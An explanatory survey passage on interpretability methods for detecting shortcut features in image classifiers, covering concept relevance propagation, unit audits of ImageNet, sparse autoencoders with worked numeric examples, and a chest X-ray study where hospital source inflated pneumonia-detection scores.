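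Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ measures how well the directions fit the concepts, each row of $C$ is one direction, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which $CC^\top$ would equal if the directions had length 1 and were all perpendicular. The directions became almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated pictures with and without each concept nearly as well as before. A very large $\alpha$ would probably produce perpendicular directions that no longer represented the concepts.

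The penalty can help with beards and neckties because some photographs show one without the other. If red and triangle always occur together, their labels are identical in every picture, so the formula cannot determine which of two perpendicular directions is "red". Only new pictures, such as red squares and blue triangles, can separate the two concepts, and the network's predictions on them would show directly which one it relies on.

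## What do a network's own units and main directions reveal?

Some methods of finding shortcuts start from the features a network has already learned, so they don't need a named concept. They show what each feature responds to, and a person judges whether that belongs to the class. The simplest features to examine are the network's own units. In a convolutional layer, the usual unit is a channel, which is the feature map that one filter produces as it moves across the image.

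### Splitting a heatmap by channel

An ordinary heatmap adds up the contributions of all channels, so two cues in the same place produce one bright patch. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate such cues by running LRP with a filter. At a chosen layer, concept relevance propagation (CRP) keeps the relevance of selected channels and sets the rest to zero. LRP's basic rule becomes

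$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the relevance that unit $j$ passes down to unit $i$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$. The set $\theta_l$ lists the channels selected at layer $l$, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ is channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The set $\theta$ holds the selections made in the layers above, including the class to explain.

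In the small network with hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$, for example, the two units had relevances of 3 and 7 for the tagged horse. Selecting only $h_1$ assigns a relevance of 1 to the shape and 2 to the tag. Selecting only $h_2$ assigns 1 to the shape and 6 to the tag. Each conditional heatmap adds up to its unit's share of the score, and the two heatmaps together give the ordinary LRP result of 2 for the shape and 8 for the tag.

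Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap was brightest on the head, which has a black eye and a red stripe, but it didn't show whether the network had responded to colour, shape or both. CRP produced separate heatmaps for a channel that responds to red spots and a channel that responds to black eyes, and both were bright on the head. The relevance totals showed that the dotted texture on the bird's body contributed more than either feature.

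People named the "red spot" and "black eyes" channels after looking at example images for each one. Researchers usually choose the images that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images where the channel has the most relevance for a class, because a channel can be active without supporting the answer. For instance, several channels responded to the buttons in pictures of both remote controls and laptops, but the channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop".

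They also tested whether these explanations help non-experts. They trained two networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Groups of 25 participants each saw a different type of explanation and judged whether the border had affected a prediction. The table gives the share of correct judgments for three of the five types.

| Explanation | Border affected the prediction | Border did not |
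|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89% | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 75% | 53% |
| Integrated gradients | 54% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CRP helped considerably, although participants rated its explanations the least clear. They knew which artefact to look for, so the study shows that CRP can help people confirm a suspicion, but not whether they would have noticed the border by themselves.

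### Typical predictions and unusual ones

A single picture can involve hundreds of channels, so nobody can study every picture in a large dataset this way. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, reduce the work by summarising each class. They compute the relevance of every channel for every training picture of class $k$ and fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these lists of scores:

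$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

Here $\nu$ is the list of scores for one picture. Each Gaussian describes one way the network recognises the class, with $\lambda_i^k$ as its share, $\mu_i^k$ as its average and $\Sigma_i^k$ as its spread. The average is called a prototype, and people inspect the training picture closest to it. The method resembles SpRAy but compares pictures by channel instead of by pixel, so it can group pictures that have the same cue in different places.

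A new prediction counts as unusual if $\log p^k(\nu)$ is low, and the difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ shows why. In one flamingo picture, water contributed more and the colour red contributed less than in the nearest prototype.

Dreyer and colleagues also directly compared relevance with activations, which the earlier tests on patched aeroplanes had not done. They took groups of eight similar animal classes and measured how well the mixture for one class could distinguish its pictures from those of the others. Across three network designs, the AUROC was 71% to 83% with relevance from LRP's epsilon rule and 54% to 58% with each channel's highest activation. This supports using relevance, although the task was to separate species rather than to find shortcuts.

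In ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic feature was a grey Chinese watermark covering the whole picture. A cluster of pictures far from the prototype showed cats sitting in cartons. The network had learned to count cat features as evidence for "carton".

An automatic warning based on low likelihood would flag a carton with a cat, which is unusual, but miss the watermark shortcut, because cartons with the watermark are typical. A person therefore still has to look at the prototypes to find the common shortcuts, which probably affect the most predictions. Someone also has to choose the number of prototypes, and the cats got their own prototype only when the researchers increased that number. The estimates also become unstable when a class has few pictures.

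### Judging the most important units of each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers to judge units directly. They used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in a version trained to withstand small changes designed to mislead it. Earlier work had found that people can interpret the units of such robust networks more easily. The last layer before the output has 2,048 units, so the researchers ranked them for each class by

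$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i) \, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on the training pictures that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight from that unit to the class score. The product is the unit's average contribution to the class.

The workers judged the five highest-ranked units for each of 232 classes. For each unit, they saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more strongly. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each unit, which counted as core for that class if most of them chose the main object and as spurious if most chose one of the other two answers.

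Of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, 160 were spurious, and these involved 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Units ranked fourth or fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so examining more units per class would probably have uncovered more spurious ones.

These labels record where people thought a cue was, not how much a classifier depends on it. To measure dependence, Singla and Feizi tested standard networks on images with noise added to either core or spurious regions. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they kept the total amount of noise similar to account for differences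 in region size. Averaged over classes, the four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core regions.

Singla and Feizi warn that the procedure may miss cues without a location, such as a person's gender, because it depends on showing people a region.

### Splitting the class score into principal components

The noise test doesn't show whether a spurious feature can make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call spurious features that can do this harmful, and they searched ImageNet for them. They examined combinations of units instead of single units.

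Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the last layer before the output and $w_k$ the weights for class $k$. Multiplying them entry by entry gives the list of each unit's contribution to the class score, $\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x)$. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these contributions vary most among the training pictures of the class. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so we can write any picture's difference from the class average $\bar\psi_k$ as

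$$\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k = \sum_l c_l(x) \, v_l$$

where $c_l(x)$ is the picture's coordinate along $v_l$, which is the dot product of $v_l$ with that difference.

The class score is the sum of the entries of $\psi_k(x)$ plus a constant $b_k$. Adding up the entries on both sides therefore splits the score by component:

$$f_k(x) = \bar f_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x), \qquad \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) = s_l \, c_l(x)$$

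Here $\bar f_k$ is the average score of the class's training pictures, and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. Only the $\alpha$ terms change from picture to picture.

Suppose there are two units, and their contributions for one picture exceed the class average by 2 and 1. The score is then 3 above average. If the components are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the picture's coordinates along them are 2 and 1. Multiplying each coordinate by the sum of its component's entries, 1.4 and 0.2, gives $\alpha_1 = 2.8$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.2$. Nearly all of the extra score comes from the first component.

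Neuhaus and colleagues generated an image for each of the 128 leading components of every class by slightly changing a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as large as possible. This also required a robust network, because with an ordinary one the result would look like noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to that class. A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated image, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha$, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all three pointed to something other than the object.

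This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the marked components, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

One of them was in the class "hummingbird". The generated image for its second component showed a bird feeder and no bird, and a feeder was visible in 15% of the training pictures. To test the feature, the researchers sorted the 9 million photographs of the OpenImages collection by $\alpha$. Among the top 625 that the robust network classified as "hummingbird", they found 77 without a hummingbird that three standard networks also put in that class. Many of these showed red flowers instead of feeders, so the researchers added photographs of feeders from the website Flickr. Some of the added photographs showed bees on the feeder, and all four networks classified these as "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

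The same procedure found graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". These photographs are disambiguating data and contain no traces of editing. However, the rest of the image is not held constant, as it was when researchers pasted a copyright tag onto a picture of a car. For example, a photograph of a feeder may also show a garden that contributes to the classifier's answer.

Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 features. They measured how well a network's probability for the class separates these pictures from test pictures that do show the object. An average AUROC of 1 would mean that the network always gives a higher class probability to pictures of the object than to pictures with only the spurious feature. The table shows results for the ConvNeXt-L network and for the robust network used in the search.

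| Network | Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of the dataset with many more classes, including "bird feeder", so training on it rewards distinguishing feeders from hummingbirds. The scores can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen in use, because a picture entered the collection only if at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified it. This selection also puts those four networks, and probably similar ones, at a disadvantage.

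The two ImageNet audits overlap only partly. Neuhaus and colleagues count 630 spurious features in 357 classes from Salient ImageNet's approach across all of ImageNet, and they attribute this total partly to its weaker criteria. Yet Salient ImageNet reports no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes in their own collection, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". A class that passes one audit may therefore still have a shortcut.

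### Units that stand apart from the rest

Both audits require people to look at every class. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) instead use a program to choose which units people should look at. They expect a unit that detects an artefact, such as a watermark, to behave differently from units that detect ordinary objects.

To compare two units, they collect images that activate each one strongly. If $\mu_j^i$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on the images for unit $i$, the distance is

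$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}, \qquad r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i, \mu_j^i), \quad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j, \mu_j^j)$$

Suppose two units each have an average activation of 4 on their own images. If each averages 0 on the other's images, their vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the distance between them is 0.71. If each averages 3 on the other's images, the vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the distance is 0.14.

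The output units for "broom" and "safe" in one ImageNet network were unexpectedly close, and the images that activated both had watermarks. Bykov and colleagues then ran an outlier-detection program on inner layers of three widely used ImageNet networks and found units that appear to detect Chinese and Latin text.

One test of the approach used a network trained to recognise 200 classes of ordinary photographs and 10 handwritten digits. As expected, the digits' output units stood out, with an AUROC of 0.90 averaged over five outlier-detection programs, compared with 0.80 for a distance based on ordinary correlation. White digits on a black background are an easy case, though. A unit for bird feeders would probably resemble many units for legitimate objects, so this search could miss it. People also have to inspect the outliers, because some detect rare but valid features.

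The example images can be synthetic, which helps when the training data is not public. One unit in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, responds to *Star Wars*. Images generated to activate the unit reveal this, but the ImageNet pictures that activate it most do not, because ImageNet has no suitable ones.

### Searching the units with words

More recent work uses CLIP itself to describe units. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the images that activate a unit most and use CRP to crop away irrelevant parts. CLIP turns each cropped image into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $\vartheta_k$, represents unit $k$. For ImageNet, about 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average.

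CLIP also turns text into vectors, and places matching images and texts close together. A person can therefore type "watermark" and retrieve the unit with the best match:

$$\vartheta^* = \underset{\vartheta}{\arg\max} \; \big\{ s(\vartheta_{\text{probe}}, \vartheta) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta) \big\}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $\vartheta_{\text{probe}}$ is the vector for the typed text, and $\vartheta_0$ is the vector for an empty text, used to remove similarity unrelated to the search term. Relevance scores from CRP then show whether the network used the unit for a given prediction.

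A search like this again requires someone to name the shortcut. An audit with SemanticLens requires less foresight. A person lists concepts that would be valid for the task and concepts that would be spurious, and the program compares every unit with both lists. Units that match neither are unexpected, and could encode a shortcut nobody named. SemanticLens labels the units automatically, but people still write the lists and interpret the unexpected units. Dreyer and colleagues' description of it as operating without human input therefore applies to the labelling, not the whole audit. The quality of the labels is also limited by how well CLIP represents the subject.

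### One unit, several meanings

A label such as "watermark" is misleading if the unit also responds to other things. Achtibat and colleagues found such a unit when they examined a picture of a safe with a watermark. CRP identified several channels that responded to the white lettering. When the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, they found that these channels helped the network but that it could still recognise the safe without them. They then looked for other classes in which one of the channels, number 361, was highly relevant. It responded to similar watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", but to whiskers in "puma" and to the web in "spider web". Deleting the channel to remove the shortcut would therefore also remove useful evidence for some classes.

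Labelling units separately for each class, as Singla and Feizi did, solves part of this problem, because Neuhaus and colleagues report that some units are core for one class and spurious for another. But a unit can also respond to two different features within one class, and its five most activating pictures may show only one of them. Singla and Feizi checked for this by having workers compare the five most activating and five least activating of the 65 pictures collected for each spurious unit. In 152 of 160 cases, most workers saw the same feature in both sets. They checked only units already labelled spurious, so the check could not reveal a shortcut in a unit labelled core.

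Averaging the CLIP vectors of a unit's example images can also hide one of the unit's meanings. Suppose 24 of a unit's 30 images show whiskers and 6 show watermarks, and that CLIP's vectors for the two are at right angles. The average vector then has a similarity of 0.97 to "whiskers" and 0.24 to "watermark", so an automatic label would be "whiskers". Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their distance has the same weakness, because it averages activations over all of a unit's images. SemanticLens includes a measure of how many different things a unit responds to, which can at least help flag unreliable labels.

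Principal components can separate features that single units mix together. In the robust network that Singla and Feizi used, the five most important units for "hummingbird" all responded to similar pictures and did not reveal the feeder, while the components picked out more varied groups of pictures. But the "hummingbird" component that revealed the feeder also picked out red flowers, perhaps because parts of the feeder imitate them. Because the components must be at right angles to each other, there can be no more of them than there are units, which may be too few for everything the network has learned. Researchers have since turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions that need not be at right angles. Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens can label the entries of such a dictionary too.

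## Can sparse dictionaries expose shortcuts nobody thought to look for?

A sparse autoencoder can give a shortcut its own dictionary entry even if nobody suspected the shortcut existed. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. People look at the entries that matter most for a prediction and judge whether each one belongs to the class.

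### More features than units

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent more than two features if few of them appear in the same picture. Suppose a horse moves the activations along (1, 1), a tag along (1, −1) and a car along (−1, 0). The first unit responds to both horses and tags, so its strongest examples would mix the two. But the two units together usually show what is in the picture. For example, (3, 3) means a horse and (−2, 0) means a car.

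Researchers call this superposition. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so they can fit a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere less than these three do.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The basic design, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compare with two variants, has an encoder and a decoder:

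$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list $z$, which holds the strength of each latent. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

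The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed activations. The second penalises the strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any one picture. A common variant, TopK, instead keeps the $k$ strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. Training requires no class or concept labels.

For the two-unit layer, an encoder could compute the horse latent as $\mathrm{ReLU}((a_1 + a_2)/2)$, the tag latent as $\mathrm{ReLU}((a_1 - a_2)/2)$ and the car latent as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1)$:

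| Picture | Activations | Horse latent | Tag latent | Car latent | Rewritten activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 | 0 | (4, 2) |
| Horse without tag | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | (3, 3) |
| Car without tag | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−2, 0) |
| Car with tag | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 0) |

The tag now has its own latent, although no unit represents the tag alone. But the encoder misses the tag on the car because the directions for "tag" and "car" partly cancel. A feature can therefore be present even when its latent is inactive.

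### Finding the latents that matter

A weaker latent can matter more to a prediction than the strongest one. Suppose the later layers compute the "horse" score as $f = 3a_1 - 2a_2$, which gives 8 for the tagged horse. One more unit of the horse entry would raise the score by 3 − 2 = 1, and one more unit of the tag entry by 3 + 2 = 5. Multiplying each increase by the strength of its latent gives contributions of 3 × 1 = 3 for the horse and 1 × 5 = 5 for the tag, so the tag ranks first even though its latent is only a third as strong.

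This ranking is gradient times input, applied to latents instead of pixels:

$$R_j = z_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} \approx f(z) - f(z \text{ with } z_j = 0)$$

One backward pass estimates every latent's contribution, but the estimate is exact only if the rest of the network is linear. The latents with the largest estimates should therefore be checked by ablation, which sets one latent to zero, decodes the result and runs it through the remaining layers. In the example, removing the tag latent leaves (3, 3), and the score falls from 8 to 3, as predicted.

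Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested this ranking on CLIP's scores for matching images with text. They deleted latents one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and report that the score fell faster with activation times gradient than with the other rankings they tried, which included integrated gradients and the size of each latent's contribution to the rewritten activations.

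People interpret latents as they do units, by looking at the images that activate them most. Dreyer and colleagues automated the first step with CLIP-based labels, as in SemanticLens. Their dictionary for one CLIP model had 17,455 latents that were active often enough to assess. It yielded 5,363 distinct labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal components. Most of the latents were hard to interpret because their strongest examples had little visible in common. Latents that reached higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.75).

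They then used two rules to flag latents for inspection. The first flags latents that contribute a lot to a prediction but match none of the expected labels. The second flags any latent whose contribution to a prediction is more than three standard deviations above its average for that class. The second rule helped them find over 220 failures, some caused by ambiguous words such as "crane" and others by text in the image or by spurious correlations.

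The second rule works better for rare features than for common ones. Suppose the tag latent contributes 5 to "horse" whenever a tag is present and 0 otherwise. If 2% of the horse photographs have the tag, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.7, so a tagged car that gets the same 5 is seven standard deviations above average. If a fifth of the horse photographs have it, as in PASCAL VOC, the average is 1 and the standard deviation 2. The tagged car is then only two standard deviations above average, so the rule doesn't flag it.

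A latent's strongest examples are sometimes enough to raise a suspicion. *BlueGlass* (2025) describes a dictionary trained on a layer of Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects in pictures. One latent responded strongly to hands and was linked to predictions of things people often hold, such as knives and phones, even when the object was missing or unclear. Someone listing suspected artefacts for a knife detector might well have left out hands.

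### Do latents in vision models capture real features?

Olson and colleagues tested dictionaries on three image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. For each encoder, they trained one linear classifier on its original output and another on the latents. They tested both on unfamiliar kinds of picture, where a classifier that relies on shortcuts is likely to fail. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the original output first and the latents second.

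| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Unusually hard photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that latents improve performance on unfamiliar data, but accuracy rose in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. The largest change was a drop of almost nine points, for DINOv2 on art.

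Their other test gives clearer support for dictionaries. They looked for latents active on all or nearly all the ImageNet classes in some natural category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Across all layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents met this standard, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's own 61,440 units. So dictionaries can recover categories that single units don't represent. However, these are valid categories from an existing list, and no such list exists for shortcuts.

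### Blurring the region and suppressing the latent

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared two ways of testing a latent. Sharma trained a convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. The network's last convolutional stage divides each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of cells with 768 activations each, and Sharma trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on these cells. The activations reconstructed from the dictionary kept 99.8% of the variance of the originals.

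Sharma ranked the latents by their average activation on their 50 strongest cells, inspected the top 100, and chose eight with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight responded to only one part. One landing-gear latent also responded to engines, and its 50 strongest examples all came from Boeing 737s.

The first test blurred the cell where the latent was strongest, or a 3 × 3 block of cells around it, and compared this with blurring a random place in the same picture. The second test zeroed the latent inside the network. The table shows averages over the eight latents.

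| Change | Fall in the true class's score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the selected cell | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random cell | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the block around the selected cell | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur the block around a random cell | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero in one cell | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the latent to zero in all 49 cells | 0.098 | 0% |

The latents pointed to regions that mattered to the classifier, but no single latent determined an answer. Sharma suggests that the evidence for a class is spread over several latents and places. The two tests also remove very different amounts, since blurring a block affects everything in up to nine cells, including parts of the aircraft unrelated to the latent.

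If setting a tag latent to zero leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, the classifier may therefore still rely on the tag, because other latents may carry it. Sharma proposes ablating related latents as a group. Editing the tag out of the picture avoids the problem because it removes the tag from all the latents at once.

### A dictionary of image patterns

A dictionary can also describe the picture itself instead of a network's activations. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, use entries $d_j$ that are small patterns of pixels, such as pen strokes. They have no encoder. For each picture $x$, they search directly for the strengths $\alpha_j$ that minimise

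$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_{j} \alpha_j d_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |\alpha_j|$$

A direct search can find dictionary entries that a fixed encoder misses. For the tagged car in the earlier example, strengths of 2 for "car" and 1 for "tag" reproduce (−1, −1) exactly.

Whatever the entries fail to reproduce goes into an extra entry, $d_0$, so the classifier still receives the original picture and gives its original answer. The dictionary then acts as an additional first layer, and LRP can pass the relevance of the pixels, $R_i$, back to the entries:

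$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{[\alpha_j d_j]_i}{x_i} \, R_i$$

Because the entries don't depend on a network, people can compare two differently built classifiers in the same terms.

Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every handwritten 6 in the MNIST training images. They tried a horizontal stripe, a dotted line that changed position, and a small signature in the corner. After training networks on these images, they ranked the dictionary entries by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark. They then subtracted the highest-ranked entries from the training images, trained new networks, and tested them on digits where the watermark was equally common in every class.

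The new networks' accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of networks trained on clean images for the stripe, within 0.2 points for the signature, and equal for the dotted line. The best results required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the entries. Ranking pixels by ordinary LRP worked less well and required removing 5.7% to 9.6% of them.

The experiment provides strong evidence about removal but little about discovery. Schnake and colleagues ranked the entries using an oracle mask, a map of exactly which pixels belonged to the watermark. The mask stands in for a person who has already recognised the artefact. Handwritten digits are also an easy case, because a stripe has nearly the same pixels every time, unlike a background such as grass.

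### Features that merge or split

Although every 6 in the training set had a watermark, the dictionary could separate the watermark from the digit, probably because other digits contain similar strokes without a watermark. If two features always occur together, no dictionary can separate them, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*.

Even a partial overlap can cause problems. Suppose some horses have no tag, but every tagged picture shows a horse and has the activations (4, 2). The dictionary can describe these pictures with its horse and tag entries, at strengths 3 and 1. It can also replace the tag entry with (4, 2) and use that entry alone, at strength 1, which reduces the penalty. The horse latent then stays at zero on tagged horses. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrower tag latent has taken over part of the broader horse latent's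 role.

Someone looking at the new latent's strongest examples would see a tag in every picture and might label the latent "tag". The latent would contribute 8 to the "horse" score, although the tag accounts for only 5, and setting the latent to zero would remove the horse as well as the tag. Adding tagged cars to the dictionary's training pictures would make the dictionary more likely to keep a separate latent for the tag.

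Features can also split as a dictionary grows. The copyright tag might get one latent in a small dictionary but two in a larger one, one for portrait photographs and one for landscape photographs. Someone who found only one of the two would underestimate how much the classifier relies on the tag.

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is often temporary. In their theory, a network's activations are built from a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that represent texts as lists of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. One latent for texts starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per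 text as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on latents per text had caused the split.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary also depend on the random seed used to start its training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only this seed. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more than those trained with a penalty on activation strength. They conclude that a dictionary is useful for breaking down activations but is not a complete list of the features a model uses.

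The 30% doesn't directly contradict the 70% that Peng and colleagues found, because their dictionary was much smaller. A smaller dictionary would mostly contain common features, which they found were more likely to persist.

Features that change from run to run may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the signal relevant to a model's predictions, while each unstable one has little effect. Some unstable features came from a small group of directions that every run recovered as a whole but divided differently, but most responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The closest equivalent in images is a rare copyright tag, so a single run could miss it. Training several dictionaries and comparing them would reduce that risk.

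The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several on DINOv2 activations. In three common types, including TopK, many latents tended to activate together. A new type called SpaDE largely avoided this, and its latents corresponded more closely to single classes.

### Better for finding concepts than for acting on them

Several studies have found that sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these failures all come from tasks in which people already know the concept. One study they review used 113 text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents did no better than those trained on the original activations. Peng and colleagues point out that converting activations into latents loses information, so a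 classifier trained on latents has less information to use.

Finding an unknown concept differs from detecting a known one because there is nothing to train a classifier on. A sparse dictionary provides candidate concepts, and people can select those that predict the outcome they are studying. One study used a dictionary to find which features of news headlines predicted how many readers engaged with them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly.

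Once a person has named the concept a latent represents, they no longer need the latent. They can label the data for that concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome. A poor latent may waste their time, but it won't invalidate the check. Similarly, someone who finds a latent for a tag can count the tags in each class and paste one onto an image of a car, and neither step depends on how cleanly the latent represents the tag.

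This check is necessary because latents can behave differently on new data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why classifiers built on latents did poorly when the data changed. The researchers had a language model read descriptions of the latents and give a lower rank to those that looked spurious. Removing them did not solve the problem, and they concluded that spurious correlations were not the main cause. They then turned to the other explanation, that the latents themselves fail to carry over to new data.

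Peng and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that the most important problems involve known concepts, such as steering a language model. They also cite newer work in which dictionaries do well on such tasks. Their main examples of success come from text, and they present the search for spurious features in medical models as a future use. Discovery also depends on which latents people inspect. Sharma inspected 100 of 8,192 latents, chosen by activation. This ranking can miss a latent that is weakly active but has a large effect on the class score.

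## What have these methods found in medical classifiers?

Researchers have found medical classifiers that rely on a hospital's equipment, the lettering on an X-ray or the background noise in a recording. Heatmaps helped identify some of these shortcuts. But the first sign of a problem often came from a simpler test, such as trying the classifier at another hospital or hiding the part of the data that should matter.

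### Pneumonia and the source of the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on images from Mount Sinai and NIH together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospital systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

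Part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Imagine a rule that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If a share $p$ of the pneumonia images and a share $q$ of the other images come from Mount Sinai, and ties count as half, the rule's AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

Over the whole collection, $p$ is 0.915 and $q$ is 0.201, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

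The rule is useless within a single hospital. The network's AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital. The pooled test had overstated the network's ability. The Indiana figure is rough, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. The second column of the table gives the result of the formula above, and the last two give the trained networks' AUROC.

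| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Same two hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

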